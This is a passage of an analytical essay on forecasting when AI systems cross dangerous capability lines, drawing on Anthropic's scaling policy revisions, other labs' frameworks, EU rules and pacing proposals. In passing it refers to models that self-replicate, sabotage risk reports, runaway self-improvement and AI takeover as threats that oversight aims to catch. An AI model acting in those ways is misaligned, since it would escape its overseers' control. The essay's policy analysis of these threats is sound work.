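All the dates so far assume a fixed doubling time, even if nobody knows its value. If AI does a growing share of AI research, the doubling time could shrink as models improve, which would bring distant crossings forward more than near ones. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. AI systems would then cross a line four doublings away after 13.8 months instead of 16, and a line 12 doublings away after 29 months instead of 48.

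Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models when such feedback sustains itself. Better AI makes research more productive, but the remaining problems also get harder. The balance is

R = χ × a/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity. The "operational closure" χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

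In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2. A capability gain of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the limit of current methods, raises later research productivity by about 1.5%, but harder problems lower it by about 2%, so R is 0.75. If χ rose to 0.8 and nothing else changed, R would be 1.2. A laboratory could therefore cross the boundary at R = 1 without a more capable model, by checking and adopting AI-generated ideas more efficiently.

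Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 on the scale and superintelligence at 0.8, and calculates when AI would reach each. The scenarios differ only in the size of *a*.

| Scenario | a | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
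| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because no measurements constrain a, the growth of χ or the rate at which research gets harder. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys, but experts' record of forecasting progress on AI benchmarks suggests this baseline may be too slow.

The pattern still shows that AI research doesn't have to become self-amplifying to change the dates. In the smooth scenario, R never reaches 1, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Strong feedback also shortens the gap between the two crossings from 72 years to less than six months. This is another source of dependence between danger lines, and a severe one, because a developer might have almost no time after the first crossing to prepare for the second.

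The feedback can only run as fast as improvements reach new models, which Burtsev assumes takes half a year. With R at 2, the effect of a small improvement can at most double every half-year, however much a laboratory spends. Research also gets harder as methods approach their limit, which eventually brings R back below 1 unless somebody finds a better approach. A shortage of chips or power could also delay the use of a capability that the software would allow.

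More computing power or more researchers can produce rapid progress even if R is not above 1. Progress can also be slow when R is above 1, because a system just past the boundary accelerates very gradually at first. AISI's shrinking doubling times are therefore weak evidence of self-amplification. For stronger evidence, forecasters would need to measure how much AI raises research productivity and how much of that gain reaches the next model.

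A company's pace of progress isn't enough to show how much AI contributes to its research. If the company uses AI throughout its research and sees no speed-up, AI may still be contributing a great deal, because research that keeps getting harder would otherwise have slowed down.

Even a reliable measurement from one company would miss part of the feedback, because in Burtsev's model laboratories also benefit from each other's advances. Suppose two similar laboratories each have an internal R of 0.8, and each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements. The combined figure is 1.1, so the pair is self-amplifying even though neither laboratory would be by itself. A forecaster who relied on either laboratory's internal figures would predict dates that are too late for the later crossings.

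## What sudden crossings do to if-then commitments

If-then commitments try to work without a precise forecast of when a crossing will happen, which nobody can make. Holden Karnofsky gave an early account of them in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer. Its main example starts with a *tripwire*, a capability that triggers stronger safeguards. Here, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer of a model with this capability may offer it only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which probably means stopping development once warning signs appear.

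Karnofsky presented this as a compromise between people who expect such models soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive. Developers add the safeguards soon if the models arrive soon, and pay for little more than some tests if the models never arrive. A commitment also helps a company plan, because a team that expects to reach the tripwire by a certain year knows how long it has to prepare.

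If-then commitments reduce risk only if developers can tell when a model reaches the line, can finish the safeguards in time, and will stop if they haven't finished. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists similar conditions for developing advanced AI safely: evaluating risk, making progress on safety, and restraining development when necessary.

### How a steep curve strains the commitment

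A steep curve magnifies measurement errors as much as progress. Suppose an attack has 20 equally hard, independent steps, and the danger line is a 50% chance of completing them all. Testers can safely test only single steps, and they see 7 failures in 200 trials. Their best estimate is a 96.5% success rate per step, or 49% for the whole attack. But the exact 95% interval for a single step runs from about 93% to 98.6%, which puts the whole attack anywhere from 23% to 75%. Estimating the attack's probability to within five percentage points would take more than 5,000 trials.

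Testing the whole attack directly would avoid this problem, but nobody can do that for a biological weapon. Karnofsky's primer describes the ideal experiment, in which people without expertise try to make and release a weapon with the model's help. It then explains why developers instead use substitutes, such as written questions, that are strictly easier than the tripwire task. A model that fails these substitutes is probably far from the line, but a model that passes may be well short of it, near it or past it.

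The curve also affects how long a developer would have to stop. Suppose the safeguards take a year to build and errors halve every four months. If an alarm sounds at a 10% completion rate, the developer has about seven months before the rate reaches the danger line at 50%, and must then stop for five. If one release takes the model from below the alarm to above the line, the developer must stop for the whole year. Sudden crossings therefore require the longest and most expensive stops, which a company is least likely to go through with.

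Restraint across an industry can also follow an all-steps rule. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. If safety requires all twelve to hold back, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that they all will is only 54%. A law that applied to every developer would act as a shared factor, making companies hold back together or not at all. That could raise the chance close to 95% even if no single company became more reliable.

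### Anthropic's lines from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first framework of this kind, and its revisions show what happened when models got near the lines. The 2023 version fixed its tests in advance and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary. That smoothness is poor reassurance, because smooth gains on the parts produce a steep rise in the whole.

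According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the numerical buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about the buffer's size. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each line. It demoted the line for models that can copy themselves and operate without human help to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would now prompt further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, called for stronger safeguards.

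In March 2025, Anthropic split its danger line for AI research in two. A model would cross the lower line if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower line, and called its assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that line, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, similar to the one that crossing it would have required.

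Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, just as Anthropic was becoming unable to tell whether a model had crossed it. According to Williams and Freund, the new policy had a single threshold for AI research, which was a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

### Steep curves and blurred evidence

When Anthropic explained the rewrite, it said that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Models had clearly approached some of the levels, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still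 ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. Nine months later, it still could not settle the question. Under an all-steps rule, with errors halving every four months, a completion rate can rise from 10% to 62% in nine months, so most of a steep crossing could take place while the evidence remains inconclusive.

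The rise can be steep and still look blurred, because steepness describes how fast the probability rises as models improve, while the blur comes from how poorly anyone can estimate it. Someone looking back years later may see a short, sharp rise, even though people at the time had only tests that were too easy and trials that were too slow. A developer therefore can't take a long period of uncertainty as a sign that the danger is growing slowly.

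Uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a danger line hurt some purposes of Anthropic's policy more than others. Inside the company, Anthropic could respond to doubt by adding safeguards early, and it says the ASL-3 safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost. But it had also hoped that reaching a line would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and its own uncertainty made the public case weak. Governments had also been slow to act, and some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

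### What version 3.0 gave up

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it has dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Security that can stop state hackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. The industry recommendations also include a "strong argument" at each danger line that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

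Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company still commits to delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Both conditions will be hard to establish. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Mythos Preview.

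Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable but deployment is justified will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

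In Anthropic's defence, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was never unconditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the next version widened this to any case where another developer was about to cross one of the lines without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had not corrected the many people who took the pledge as binding, and some of them have since lost trust in its promises. But Williams and Freund would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a commitment it won't honour.

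Another argument for the change is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting a crossing, because an admission would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This incentive is more dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, because if reasonable people could defend either verdict, the consequences of each can easily decide which one is chosen. Version 3.0 makes a crossing easier to admit by making less depend on the admission, which probably improves detection but reduces the willingness to stop.

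The record since then supports both sides. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic held back releases even though it had no binding pledge, but it also chose the timing and extent of the pause itself.

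### OpenAI, Google and the European Union

OpenAI's framework ties stronger responses to higher risk levels. In the version that Karnofsky's primer describes, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if its risk was "high" or lower. The company still distinguishes High from Critical. The "cannot rule out" standard that it applied to Astra works well when evidence is unclear, but it helps less with sudden jumps, because the response still depends on assessing a model that already exists.

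Google's alert thresholds give no advance warning if a model passes both the alert level and the critical level between two assessments. Google's 2024 framework provided for pausing development or deployment if a model reached an evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready, but it let the company choose safeguards case by case. The current version similarly lets Google choose how to respond to an alert.

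The European Union has given parts of this approach a legal basis. The safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, details duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. Measure 4.1 also requires them to include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around.

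These are largely the right elements, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so two developers could comply with margins that differ by many months of progress. If both stated their margins in months, along with the pace of improvement they assumed, a regulator could at least compare them.

Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution instead of a single date, and the Code lets them draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Because each company has private data about its next models, pooling forecasts could help more than an ordinary survey, but it would not remove errors they all share.

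### A line drawn on the rate of progress

Anthropic's AI research threshold no longer depends only on what a model can do. Under version 3.4, it is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise see, AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely to follow. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Progress here is multiplicative, so if training methods and computing power together normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, double the rate would mean an 81-fold gain.

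A trigger of this kind has an advantage when curves are steep. Faster general progress moves models towards every danger line at once, so a speed-up can serve as a warning about lines for which nobody has a good test. It also means that any margin developers have set in months is shrinking.

But a cut-off on the rate produces the same sudden verdicts as a cut-off on ability. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

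Even with inside access, METR found the evidence hard to interpret. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the redacted material.

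Anthropic's own verdict then changed within about a week. In early November, its share prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an amended prospectus on 10 November said the company had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A document dated 9 November said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

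Acting on an expectation makes sense when a threshold is hard to measure until it is too late. But the policy attaches duties such as compulsory outside review to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross this threshold. If the pace of research has crossed the threshold but no particular model has, it is unclear when those duties begin.

The threshold also deliberately excludes some cases where AI is greatly speeding up research. In July, Anthropic specified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose AI triples the pace of research while harder problems cut it to a third. The overall pace is unchanged, so the threshold is not met. If somebody then found a way around the hard problems, the pace could triple with little warning. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement,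 and two effects that keep cancelling out suggest a steady trend instead. That is reasonable, but a second measurement is still needed to track how much of the work AI is doing.

### Rungs, common floors and early safeguards

With several thresholds, a developer can respond in stages. Version 3.4 acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, may be sensible for AI research. The placement of these thresholds matters a great deal. A single release that halves errors twice would go from just under a 10% completion rate to above 50%, crossing seemingly well-spaced thresholds at 10%, 30% and 50% all at once.

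It would be better to space the rungs by how much improvement the model still needs. In a 32-step attack with equally hard steps, a model completes about 5 steps on average when it is 12 months away from finishing half its attempts, about 10 at 8 months and about 17 at 4 months. If the rungs were set at those step counts, the same release, starting just below the first, would pass two and still leave about four months before that point. This works only if testers know the steps and no single step is a bottleneck.

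Lighter safeguards at the lower rungs also make early action easier to justify. If a late alarm is 19 times as bad as a false one, the full set of safeguards is worth adding at a 5% chance of danger. A partial safeguard that is a fifth as burdensome and prevents half the harm is worth adding at 2%.

A common floor is a minimum trigger that applies to every developer, such as the one Anterola and colleagues base on AISI's 32-step simulation. It does little to improve detection, but it makes stopping easier, because a company that stops at the floor can expect its rivals to stop there too. The floor has to be low enough to catch weaker developers in time, and clear enough that nobody can dispute whether a model has reached it. A test with a definite ending works better for this than a judgment about whether a model offers "significant" help.

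A company can prepare for both sudden crossings and uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold most simply by building safeguards before anyone knows whether the model needs them. Anthropic did this with ASL-3 and with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. A company can't put in place protections that nobody has invented, but it can start the research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to exploratory projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, though these are public targets that the company may miss without breaking the policy.

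### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the industry should slow capability improvements so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, which states would be free to exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

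The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. The rule is attractive for steep crossings because the wait starts when training ends, without anyone first having to show that the model is dangerous. Testers therefore get some time even when the evidence is unclear.

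The disagreement is mostly about how long a delay this would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimate the delay from applying the rule throughout an AI-driven acceleration of research. The first gives median estimates for two milestones, and the second estimates the delay to superintelligence.

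| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that even the 60-day wait falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing could provide. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they do not independently confirm each other. Lifland also says the uncertainty is high. Four extra months would still be worth having, since errors halve in that time at the pace assumed here, but they would not be enough for safeguards that take years.

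The wording may weaken the rule further. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, a company could release a series of models, each with gains just short of "significant", and make a large gain overall without ever triggering a wait. Measuring each new model against the last one that completed a waiting period would prevent this.

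Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has also put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates from a model that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but thinks that figure is slightly too low. Most progress continues in the meantime because research does. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares AI development to driving in thick fog near a cliff. The driver should stop, because driving a little slower is not much safer when nobody knows where the edge is.

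Other critics reject waiting for a line at all. Amodei's proposal would let governments block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a similar scheme, in which developers have to convince auditors that each model is safe before they deploy it. Westover argues that even a driver who knows where the cliff is should not wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also doubts that anyone can make a principled case that a very capable model is safe. Auditors would then face the same zone of ambiguity as companies, and under strong commercial pressure to continue, they might approve dangerous models on the basis of weak arguments.

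One alternative that needs no danger line is to cap the share of computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The rest would go to customers and to other research, including safety. Companies would first disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. This cap is much easier to define than a dangerous ability, and it works the same way however steeply capabilities rise.

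Pacing also slows harmless progress along with dangerous progress, and it requires governments or companies to accept that sacrifice before any model has crossed a line. If-then commitments were attractive because they postponed it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one. Larsen and Dean think that even a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.
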